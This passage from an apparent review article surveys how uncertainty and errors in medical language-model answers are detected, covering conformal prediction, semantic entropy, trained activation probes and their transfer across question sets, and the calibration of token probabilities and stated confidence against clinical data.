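The first step uses questions with known answers, 320 from each common specialty. The model answers each one 20 times. If 17 of the 20 answers to "Which organ produces insulin?" are right, the question gets a score of 1 − 17/20 = 0.15. The software sets the cutoff, $\hat{q}$, at the 90th percentile of these scores.

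For a new question, the model again answers 20 times. The set includes every option $o$ whose share of the answers $\hat{p}(o)$ is large enough:

$$1 - \hat{p}(o) \le \hat{q}$$

Suppose a model answers pulmonary embolism 13 times out of 20, pneumonia 6 times and pleurisy once. With Llama 3.1 70B's cutoff of 0.65, an option needs at least 7 of the 20 answers, so the set contains only pulmonary embolism. With DeepSeek's cutoff of 0.75, an option needs only 5, so the set also includes pneumonia.

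| Model | Majority answer right | Right answer in set | Average set size | Right answer among the 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 | 95.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 | 98.3% |

Llama missed the target by 4.5 percentage points, too much to explain by chance with about 870 questions. Like ProbeGuard's guarantee, this one requires the new questions to resemble those used to set the cutoff, and for Llama they apparently didn't. Llama's semantic entropy had been among the better ones, so a good uncertainty score doesn't ensure good sets.

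OpenBioLLM met the target only by including more options in its answer sets. Those sets contained the right answer about as often as DeepSeek's single majority answer was right, so a doctor would probably prefer the single answer.

The last column of the table shows that Llama never gave the right answer in 20 attempts on 4.6% of questions. No set built from its answers to those questions could have included the right one, however uncertain the model was about the answers it gave.

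OpenBioLLM's coverage was 92.4% in cardiology and 86.2% in infectious diseases, though with 145 questions in each, both figures are compatible with 90%.

### What option letters hide

Patients and doctors rarely give a model four options to choose from. The list may include diagnoses the model would not have produced on its own, and one of the options is always right. The software also doesn't have to judge what an answer means.

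The drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy when Testoni and Calixto removed the options was typical of the three models they tested this way.

| Model | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | Brier score with options | Brier score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 37% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points even though the marking was lenient. It accepted "third-generation cephalosporin", for example, where the official answer was the specific drug ceftriaxone.

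The Brier scores are more worrying than they look. Giving every answer a constant confidence equal to GPT-5.1's accuracy would score about 0.10 with options and 0.21 without. For all three models, semantic entropy scored better than such a constant with options and worse without them. It may still have ranked the free-text answers usefully, but Testoni and Calixto don't report AUROC for them.

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) converted 1,644 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology to a short-answer format and sampled ten answers to each from GPT-4o. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. For answers longer than 60 characters, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.73.

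Three specialists also checked the groups for 105 questions. They judged the grouping fully successful for only 30% of the questions, which required each group to have a distinct meaning and every answer to be in the right group. This test is strict, because one misplaced answer out of ten fails it, and it doesn't separate false splits from false merges. Still, it comes closest to directly measuring grouping errors on medical answers, and it found that they were common. Semantic entropy apparently works despite many of these errors, because answers to a question the model can't answer reliably usually fall into several groups even when some are misplaced.

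Semantic entropy may work less well in longer clinical documents. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapted it to summaries of hospital records by having a model explain each sentence ten times and comparing the explanations. This method scored between 0.54 and 0.64 at detecting errors. Because the summaries already existed, it measured how consistently the model explained a sentence, which is a less direct sign of error than disagreement among the model's own answers.

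Exam questions also leave out some of the cases where a doctor most needs a warning. They supply the relevant history and have an agreed answer, whereas a real patient may not mention an ulcer that makes ibuprofen dangerous. On harder problems, agreement between a model's repeated answers can be a misleading measure of its uncertainty, even when the question includes the relevant facts. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested OpenAI's o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 on clinical problems. Their accuracy was low, but their repeated answers agreed often enough to make them look overconfident.

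## Error detectors trained on one kind of question and used on another

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no disagreement to measure, but its internal state may still differ from its state when it is right. A supervised detector tries to learn this difference from answers already marked right or wrong. It needs only one answer per question and can be accurate on questions like those in its training data, but it often does much worse on others. This is a problem in medicine, where marked answers are scarce.

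### Learning from marked answers

To build a detector, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions and mark each one right or wrong. They also record the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads the question and writes the answer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the marks from the activations. A common choice is logistic regression:

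$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. With activations of 1.2 and −0.4, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6, the sum is 1.0 and the probability of error is 0.73. A real probe may use thousands of activations. Some detectors use token probabilities instead.

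Nothing in this procedure requires the model's answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues note that a trained detector can spot errors other than confabulations.

Marking answers takes little work when an exam supplies an answer key. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used about 21,000 marked medical answers from each of four models. Free text takes much more. To mark an unsupported statement in a hospital summary, a clinician has to check it against the patient's record, which *Reverse Probing* describes as slow, costly and difficult to scale. *Reverse Probing* reports only two known public collections of clinical summaries with such marks, each containing 100 summaries.

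Software can do some of the marking. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web to check names, dates and citations in long answers. A person who marked 50 of the same items agreed with 84% of Claude's labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A detector trained on such labels will learn some of Claude's mistakes.

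The obvious way to save money is to train a detector on general questions, where labels are plentiful, and use it on medical ones.

### From general questions to biomedical ones

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an error detector still works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Their detector was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, trained on 400 questions. It did worse than semantic entropy even on the kind of question it was trained on, and its performance fell further when they trained it on one of five question sets and tested it on another. Because 400 questions is a small sample for a classifier with thousands of inputs, the performance of a detector trained on more questions might have fallen less.

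Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Answers Stray from Questions*. They trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then ran them on BioASQ, the life sciences set, without further training. One detector was SAPLMA, an established probe that uses the answer's activations. The table gives AUROCs on BioASQ, and its last column is for SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that compares ten sampled answers and needs no training.

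| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Yao and colleagues' probe, trained on general questions | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

SAPLMA lost most of its value when the questions changed. Yao and colleagues' own probe lost much less. It starts from the idea that an answer's activations reflect the subject of the question as well as whether the answer is right. If $h_Q$ and $h_A$ are the activations at the end of the question and the answer, the probe uses only the part of $h_A$ at right angles to $h_Q$:

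$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

With $h_Q = (2, 0)$ and $h_A = (3, 1)$, the part of $h_A$ along $h_Q$ is $(3, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$. In the two Qwen models, the activations differed less between general and biomedical questions after this subtraction.

Part of the improvement comes from selecting which layers and neurons the probe uses. With this selection but no subtraction, the probe scored 0.66 on Qwen3-14B and 0.72 on the larger Qwen model, achieving at least half of the full probe's gain over SAPLMA in both cases. SINdex still scored higher than the transferred probe on all four models, but the probe is faster, adding about 2% to the time needed to generate one answer.

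Medical vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because detectors also fail when moved between non-medical subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and computer code. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others. The tasks also differ in form, so "wrong" means something different in each. In one, the model has to identify the sentiment of a financial statement, and in another it has to decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw.

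Detectors transfer better when the form of the question stays the same. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on TriviaQA using fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. Their accuracy was 70% to 84% on TriviaQA and 66% to 76% on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, where classifiers using the same number of random neurons scored 53% to 67%. For five of the six models, the H-Neurons classifier was more accurate on BioASQ than on the general questions in NQ-Open. We would expect the opposite if biomedical terms were the main obstacle to transfer.

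Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated this work with Gemma 3 4B. Their detector had an AUROC on BioASQ of 0.97 when trained on BioASQ and 0.87 when trained on TriviaQA. These figures overstate how well the method would work in real use, because the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always got right or always got wrong. Real use would also include questions the model gets right only some of the time.

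The marking could also have let the detector score well just by recognising the type of question. The software accepted an answer only if it contained the reference wording, so questions with one-word references were much easier to get right than those with long phrases. Such a shortcut might explain why transfer was so uneven, with the BioASQ detector scoring only 0.63 on TriviaQA.

Together, these studies suggest that the loss depends heavily on the detector's design. They are fairly good evidence about short biomedical questions but weak evidence about clinical text, because BioASQ's research questions, such as what a protein does, have little in common with a note that says "No CP or fevers".

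Obeso and colleagues came closer to clinical use by training probes on long answers to general prompts and on TriviaQA, then testing them on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes were far better than semantic entropy and token entropy at finding invented details. The training prompts included some biomedical topics, such as how viral DNA replicates, so the subject wasn't entirely new. The probe scores every token and rates a name by its highest-scoring token, so a high score on one part of a drug name isn't averaged away when the tokenizer splits the name.

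Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers did not do as well on long ones. This is a reason to be cautious about using a detector trained on short trivia answers to check a discharge summary.

### Transfer within medicine

Vankadaru and colleagues trained an error detector on one set of medical questions and used it on another. The detector was a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer, recorded when the model finishes reading the question and starts to answer. They tested BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, which all have extra medical training, and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B.

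The four question sets were the MedMCQA and MedQA exams and two versions of PubMedQA, a set of yes-no-maybe questions. One version is small and labelled by experts, and the other is large and generated automatically. The table's rows show the detector's training set, and its columns show the test set.

| Model and training set | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
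| BioMistral: MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| BioMistral: MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| BioMistral: PubMedQA, automatic | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| BioMistral: PubMedQA, labelled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1: MedMCQA | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1: MedQA | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1: PubMedQA, automatic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1: PubMedQA, labelled | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

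The BioMistral detector trained on MedMCQA scored 0.72 on that set, 0.61 on MedQA, and 0.49 on labelled PubMedQA, which is no better than guessing. The drop from 0.72 to 0.61 overstates the harm from training on different questions, because even a detector trained on MedQA scored only 0.66 there. On labelled PubMedQA, a detector trained on that set scored 0.38 higher than the MedMCQA one.

All four sets use professional medical language, so a lack of medical vocabulary in the training questions can't explain why detectors trained on PubMedQA were almost useless on exams. The topics differ, since PubMedQA is about research findings and exams are often about patients. The form of the answer and the kinds of mistakes the model can make also differ.

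The automatic version of PubMedQA shows how much the labels can matter. BioMistral got only 4.5% of the questions in it wrong. If the correct answer is nearly always "yes" and the model nearly always gives it, most errors will be on the few questions whose answer is "no". A detector could then reach 0.95 by recognising those questions, without learning anything about uncertainty that would help on an exam.

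Differences between the question sets may also inflate the study's main result. Vankadaru and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 for BioMistral over all four sets combined, which is higher than the detectors achieved on either exam set. BioMistral got 61% of MedMCQA questions and 57% of MedQA questions wrong, but a much smaller share of the questions in the other two sets. A detector that scored each answer only by its question set's error rate would reach an AUROC of 0.72. Some of the 0.81 may therefore come from recognising the type of question.

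Llama's detectors transferred better between the exams, at 0.76 and 0.82. Llama was also much more accurate, with errors on 22% of MedMCQA and 29% of MedQA questions. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA got 71% to 75% wrong, about what guessing among four options would produce. Their exam detectors scored only 0.58 to 0.61 even on the exam they were trained on, probably because so many of the models' right answers were lucky guesses. Their poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that medical training makes the signal less portable than general training does.

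The study's results also suggest that the signal isn't limited to a few special neurons. For BioMistral, a probe using 500 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe. Changing the activity of the most informative neurons didn't reliably make answers more accurate, so a working detector doesn't provide a way to correct the errors it finds.

### Detectors that compare several models

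CHECK, a system for finding errors in medical answers, provides the main evidence that a trained detector can keep its accuracy on new medical material. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, combined a database of clinical trials with a classifier that works without the database. The classifier passes a finished answer through five language models and records the probabilities that each assigns at every token. It uses the entropy of each distribution and the differences between models, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

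$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose one model gives the final letter of sotorasib's target as "C" with probability 0.9 and "D" with probability 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The divergence between them is 1.76 nats; it would be zero if their probabilities matched. Measuring this divergence might help detect errors on new topics, because disagreement between models means much the same in cardiology as in oncology, whereas a pattern of activations may be tied to a subject.

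The training answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. The same model judged its own answers against the database. The classifier had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.95 on held-out answers about trials and 0.96 on disease descriptions from a different source, the UMLS.

The AUC of 0.95 may be partly due to how the researchers chose their examples. Llama answered some questions with a summary of the trial in its prompt and others with only the title. Going by the paper's percentages, about 99% of the errors would have come from title-only answers, while 72% of the correct answers came from prompts with a summary. A classifier that could only tell whether the prompt included a summary would detect errors with an AUC of about 0.85.

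That shortcut wouldn't work on the disease descriptions, so the 0.96 is in one way more convincing. But GPT-4o wrote those descriptions and then rewrote them with deliberate medical errors, and other models should assign low probability to many of the altered statements. Mistakes that a model makes without being asked to, and that other models share, are likely to be harder to detect.

A similar test on HealthBench shows that deliberate errors can be easy to detect. GPT-4o identified its own falsified answers with 96.2% accuracy when simply asked, and a new version of the classifier, trained on HealthBench answers, reached 98.4%. Because of that training, the classifier's score doesn't measure transfer.

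CHECK's results on GPT-4o's real mistakes are more modest and more useful. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's MedQA answers by the classifier's estimate of error. Accuracy was above 96% in the 30% of answers with the lowest estimates, and between 70% and 87% in the 40% with the highest. They then had GPT-4o reason through the riskier questions 12 times and took a majority vote, which raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%.

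Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues accept that the classifier can't catch a falsehood that models have learned from their training data, because the falsehood looks just like a fact. They rely on the database or a human expert for those cases.

Extra medical training doesn't seem to make models better at finding errors. The *MedHallu* benchmark pairs questions from PubMedQA with false answers written by a language model and tests whether other models can spot them. General-purpose models did better than medically tuned ones. Cavus and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction with trained detectors, whose AUROC on BioASQ was 0.97 for Gemma and 0.96 for MedGemma, its medical counterpart. If unfamiliar terms were the main difficulty, medical training should have helped.

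### Scoring each token of a clinical summary

Most of these detectors give one score to a whole answer. A discharge summary may contain a single wrong drug or date among many correct statements, so a clinician needs to know which words to check. Reverse Probing scores every token, and it works on existing summaries, whoever wrote them.

The software passes each summary through a language model twice, once with the hospital's account of the patient's stay in the prompt and once without it. At each position, it records the probability that the model gives to the token actually in the summary. The change shows how much the record supports the token:

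$$\text{support}_i = \ln p_i(\text{with record}) - \ln p_i(\text{without record})$$

Suppose a summary tells a patient to continue metoprolol. If the drug name has a probability of 0.60 with the record and 0.05 without it, its support is 2.48 nats. If the record never mentions the drug, those probabilities might be 0.04 and 0.05, for a support of −0.22 nats.

This is one of up to 454 measurements per token for the smaller models, and 886 for the largest, which fall into four groups:

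- **Distributional signals** show how the predictions change when the record is removed, and how probable the neighbouring tokens are.
- **Semantic signals** describe the model's prediction at one position, including its entropy.
- **Internal signals** come from the activations and from how much attention the model pays to the record.
- **Medical knowledge signals** include whether the token belongs to a medical term and how common it is.

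A classifier learns from expert labels how to combine them. Two medical experts had marked every statement that the hospital record didn't support in the two collections mentioned earlier, 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model. The marked statements made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the generated ones.

Because so few tokens were unsupported, the researchers preferred AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported as the threshold changes. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones. The table compares Reverse Probing with the best of eight other methods for each model.

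| Model | Doctors' summaries: best other method | Reverse Probing | Generated summaries: best other method | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

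The method's gains were large on doctors' summaries but smaller on generated ones, which are the kind a hospital using a language model would need to check. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gains on generated summaries almost disappeared. The method processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while methods based on repeated sampling took seven or eight hours.

The comparison favours Reverse Probing because its classifier learned from the experts' labels, while most of the other methods used no labels and were designed for text the model itself generates. Part of the gain therefore comes from the labelled data. The test sample is also small, since a fifth of the generated summaries would contain only about 23 unsupported passages.

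An unsupported statement may still be true. Summaries written by doctors contained more unsupported statements than generated summaries did, perhaps because the doctors knew things about their patients that weren't in the record. A high score is a reason to check a statement against other sources before deleting it.

Medical vocabulary mattered less than one might expect. The most consistently useful measurement was the change in the model's raw scores when the record was removed, followed by the average probability of neighbouring tokens. The researchers suggest that neighbours help because medical concepts often span several tokens. Adding more information about medical terms together with a wider window of neighbours slightly lowered performance for several models.

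The signal from neighbouring tokens mattered more in doctors' summaries, while the effect of the record mattered more in generated ones. A hospital that trained the classifier on its doctors' writing might therefore need new labels before using it on a model's summaries. The researchers tested only discharge summaries and leave open whether the method would work on radiology reports or progress notes.

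## Token probability and stated confidence for diagnosis

The scores in the earlier sections estimate whether a model's answer is right. A doctor deciding whether to order a test instead needs the probability that the patient has a disease. In a 2025 study of hospital records, neither the model's probability for the word "yes" nor the percentage it stated when asked was a useful estimate of this, although token probabilities are a fairly good guide to errors on exam questions.

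### The next word and the patient

The pre-test probability is the probability, before a test result is known, that a patient has a disease. Doctors start from the prevalence, the share of similar patients who have the disease, and adjust it up or down for the patient's own symptoms and measurements.

Suppose 11% of the patients on a ward have heart failure and 43% have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A test for each condition detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without the condition. Among 1,000 patients, the heart failure test is positive for 99 who have it and 89 who don't, so a positive result means a 53% chance of heart failure. For sepsis the figures are 387 and 57, so a positive result means an 87% chance.

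A language model learns which words tend to follow a passage in its training text, and this can differ a lot from how often a disease occurs. Authors seldom write up patients who turned out to be fine. If most published cases of breathlessness and swollen legs therefore name heart failure, a model asked whether such a patient has it may give "yes" a high probability. The model's probability can also be too low. For a patient with an 11% risk, "no" is the better answer, and a model might give it a probability of 0.99. That leaves 0.01 for "yes", which is eleven times too low as a probability of disease.

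The two numbers would be the same in a perfectly calibrated model, since "yes" is right exactly when the patient has the disease. Training on text doesn't guarantee this calibration, so it has to be tested.

Doctors are not very good at these estimates either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's stated percentages on five short cases with those of 553 clinicians. In the pneumonia case, the correct pre-test probability was 25% to 42%, but GPT-4's median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. After a positive test for breast cancer, the correct probability was 3% to 9%. GPT-4's estimate was 8% and the clinicians' was 50%. GPT-4 did worse on a case that was described in the question as a urinary tract infection, although the patient only had harmless bacteria. After a positive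 test, it estimated a 90% chance of infection, when the correct figure was at most 8%.

Large language models still seem to be weak at probability calculations. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy overall, with errors concentrated in questions that involve changing scientific knowledge or the kind of reasoning used in the ward example.

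### Records of 660 hospital patients

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Expert physicians had reviewed the charts and recorded who had sepsis (43%), arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm, 16%) and congestive heart failure (11%). Software turned each patient's age, vital signs, blood tests and level of alertness into a long sentence beginning "Hospitalized patient of age", which was the input to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B Chat.

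The researchers got probabilities from the models in three ways. They asked "Does the patient have sepsis?" with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", and applied softmax to the scores of the two letters. They also asked how likely the disease was and took the percentage the model stated. Finally, they fed the model's last-layer activations (embeddings) to XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees. For comparison, they also trained XGBoost directly on the raw measurements.

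AUROC has a slightly different meaning here, the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average AUROC was 49.9 for token probabilities and 50.9 for stated percentages, no better than guessing.

XGBoost on the raw measurements did best for all three diagnoses. XGBoost on embeddings taken from the models' activations came closest and almost matched it for sepsis. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that was missing from the models' answers. But that information may just have been the blood test values, and the classifier learned from labelled patients what those values meant.

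The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave every patient nearly the same risk for every disease. The table shows the expected calibration errors.

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on raw measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral: token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral: stated percentage | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
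| Mistral: XGBoost on embeddings | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3: token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3: stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3: XGBoost on embeddings | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Token probability has the lowest error for sepsis, but only because sepsis was common. Giving every patient a probability of 0.33 would produce errors of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 for the three diseases, roughly the same as both models' errors. In the ward example, a doctor who used 0.33 as the starting probability of heart failure would take a positive test to mean an 82% chance of the disease, when the true chance was 53%.

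Llama's error of 0.77 for heart failure suggests that its stated percentages averaged nearly 90%. When the text also gave the patient's sex, the error fell to 0.01. A change that large is hard to explain medically and suggests that the percentages depended more on the prompt than on the patient.

The narrow band of token probabilities is also odd, because it means the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" varied by only about 0.06 across all patients and diagnoses, in two models of very different sizes. I would expect even small changes in a prompt to cause more variation, so the way the software extracted the scores may be partly responsible. But the stated percentages don't depend on that step, and they ranked patients no better.

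### Token probabilities on exam questions

Token probabilities worked much better in the exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues. They recorded the probability of each model's answer letter and also asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. The table compares the two measures on questions from the American medical licensing exam.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
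|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, usually a multiple of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

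For GPT-4o, the best threshold on token probability would send about 28% of answers for review and catch 87% of the errors. The best threshold on stated confidence would send 38% and catch 74%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions. The token probability threshold rounded to 100%, so the probabilities were much more useful for ranking answers than for estimating the actual chance that an answer was right.

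Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on about 10,000 questions from exams in India, mainland China, Taiwan and France, in English, Chinese and French. Token probability again did better than stated confidence. It was weakest for small models on the mainland Chinese exam, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found the same advantage for token probability across six open models and five medical datasets. Each question had only two options, yet the models sometimes chose one and then stated a probability below 50% for it.

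### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference. Llama 3 70B was one of the two models that failed on hospital records, and its close successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.84 on the exam.

A more important difference is that an exam question has an answer a knowledgeable reader can work out, whereas a set of blood tests often doesn't settle the diagnosis. On exam questions, a model's uncertainty mostly reflects gaps in its knowledge, and token probabilities capture some of that uncertainty. With the hospital records, even a model with complete medical knowledge would have been uncertain, and it would have needed the rate of the disease among patients with similar results at that hospital. XGBoost could learn this rate from the other patients, but the language models were given no labelled examples.

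The inputs were also very different. Exam writers choose symptoms and history that point to the answer. Gao and colleagues gave the models about 25 measurements with no symptoms or history. Their published list doesn't include heart rate, and an arrhythmia would be very hard to recognise without it.

Token probabilities can work well on real hospital text. They did on one of the datasets that Gu and colleagues used, which contained progress notes from 200 patients and questions about matters such as marital status and tobacco use. This was presumably because the notes usually contained the answer.

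Finally, the answer formats differed, although both studies used the probability of a single letter. The exam study scored whichever option the model chose, and a model can often pick the best-fitting option without an accurate estimate of how common any of them is. The hospital study always scored "Yes", which requires an absolute estimate of risk. Likewise, the stated figure in the exam study was the model's confidence in an answer it had just given, while in the hospital study it was an estimate of a patient's risk.

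### Newer models on patient records

More recent models do better than chance on patient records. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 the measurements of intensive care patients and asked it to state the probability of death or sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.84 for death and 0.72 for sepsis, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for the best conventional models trained on such records.

The sepsis result is weaker than it looks because only 4% of those patients had the condition. GPT-5.1's AUPRC, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, was 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for random scores and 0.57 for the best conventional model.

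Token probabilities can become uninformative when a model reasons before it answers. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the chosen answer ranged from 0.5 to 1. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, the lowest probability for any patient was 0.9998. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the model then only had to repeat it. The probability therefore measured how well the answer matched the verdict and gave almost no information about the patient.

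Jang and colleagues' system, TRIAGE, trains a model to write out the evidence for each outcome, without stating a verdict, before it answers. On the same hospital database, the resulting token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than the best conventional model's. But the system needed thousands of labelled patient records, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary chat model's token probabilities can be used as risk estimates.

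Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities at all, so a stated figure is often the only quick option.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

On exam questions, newer models' stated confidence is usually closer to their accuracy, but much of the improvement comes from getting more answers right. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) tested 48 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 300 exam questions. Llama 2 70B averaged 87% confidence and 38% accuracy, while the much newer o1-preview averaged 92% confidence and 82% accuracy. The gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.49 and 0.10, are also the models' expected calibration errors. The gap is smaller for o1-preview because its accuracy is more than double that of Llama 2 70B, while its confidence is only slightly higher.

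None of the models was good at identifying its own errors. The highest AUROC was 0.63, and o1-preview scored 0.58. Confidence also stayed about the same as questions became harder for human test-takers. Nearly half of the questions came with images that the models didn't see, which should have lowered their confidence.

GPT-5 shows some improvement on this point, though not a large one. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, gave both models 120 questions from a Polish gastroenterology exam. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or lower on 13 questions and got six of them wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning. But it rated its other ten wrong answers 9 or 10. (The study counted two questions that the examiners had withdrawn as wrong for both models.)

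The table combines results from two other 2026 studies. Boie and colleagues used 2,000 medical exam questions. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 94 multiple-choice cases with images, on which median human accuracy was 59%. The ultrasound figures are for each model's first answer.

| Model | Exam: accuracy | Exam: ECE | Ultrasound: accuracy | Ultrasound: ECE | Ultrasound: AUROC |
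|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.13 | 44% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.06 | 67% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.06 | 49% | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemini (2.5 on the exam, 3 Pro on ultrasound) | 90% | 0.09 | 74% | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The newer models were better calibrated than GPT-4o in both studies. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model Boie and colleagues tested, was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower calibration error (0.09 versus 0.13).

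However, good calibration on exam questions didn't carry over to ultrasound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error on the exam, but its accuracy fell by 40 points on the ultrasound cases and its confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on ultrasound, yet its first stated confidence was close to useless for finding its errors. With only 94 cases, the AUROCs are uncertain by about ±0.1.

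Han and colleagues got better results by combining stated confidence with agreement among 20 repeated answers. They multiplied the share of runs that gave a particular diagnosis by the average confidence in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose the same diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 48%. This raised the AUROC to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5, though the researchers tested the score on the same cases they used to devise it. Twenty runs took GPT-5 almost half an hour per case.

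## Whether models decline clinical questions they cannot answer

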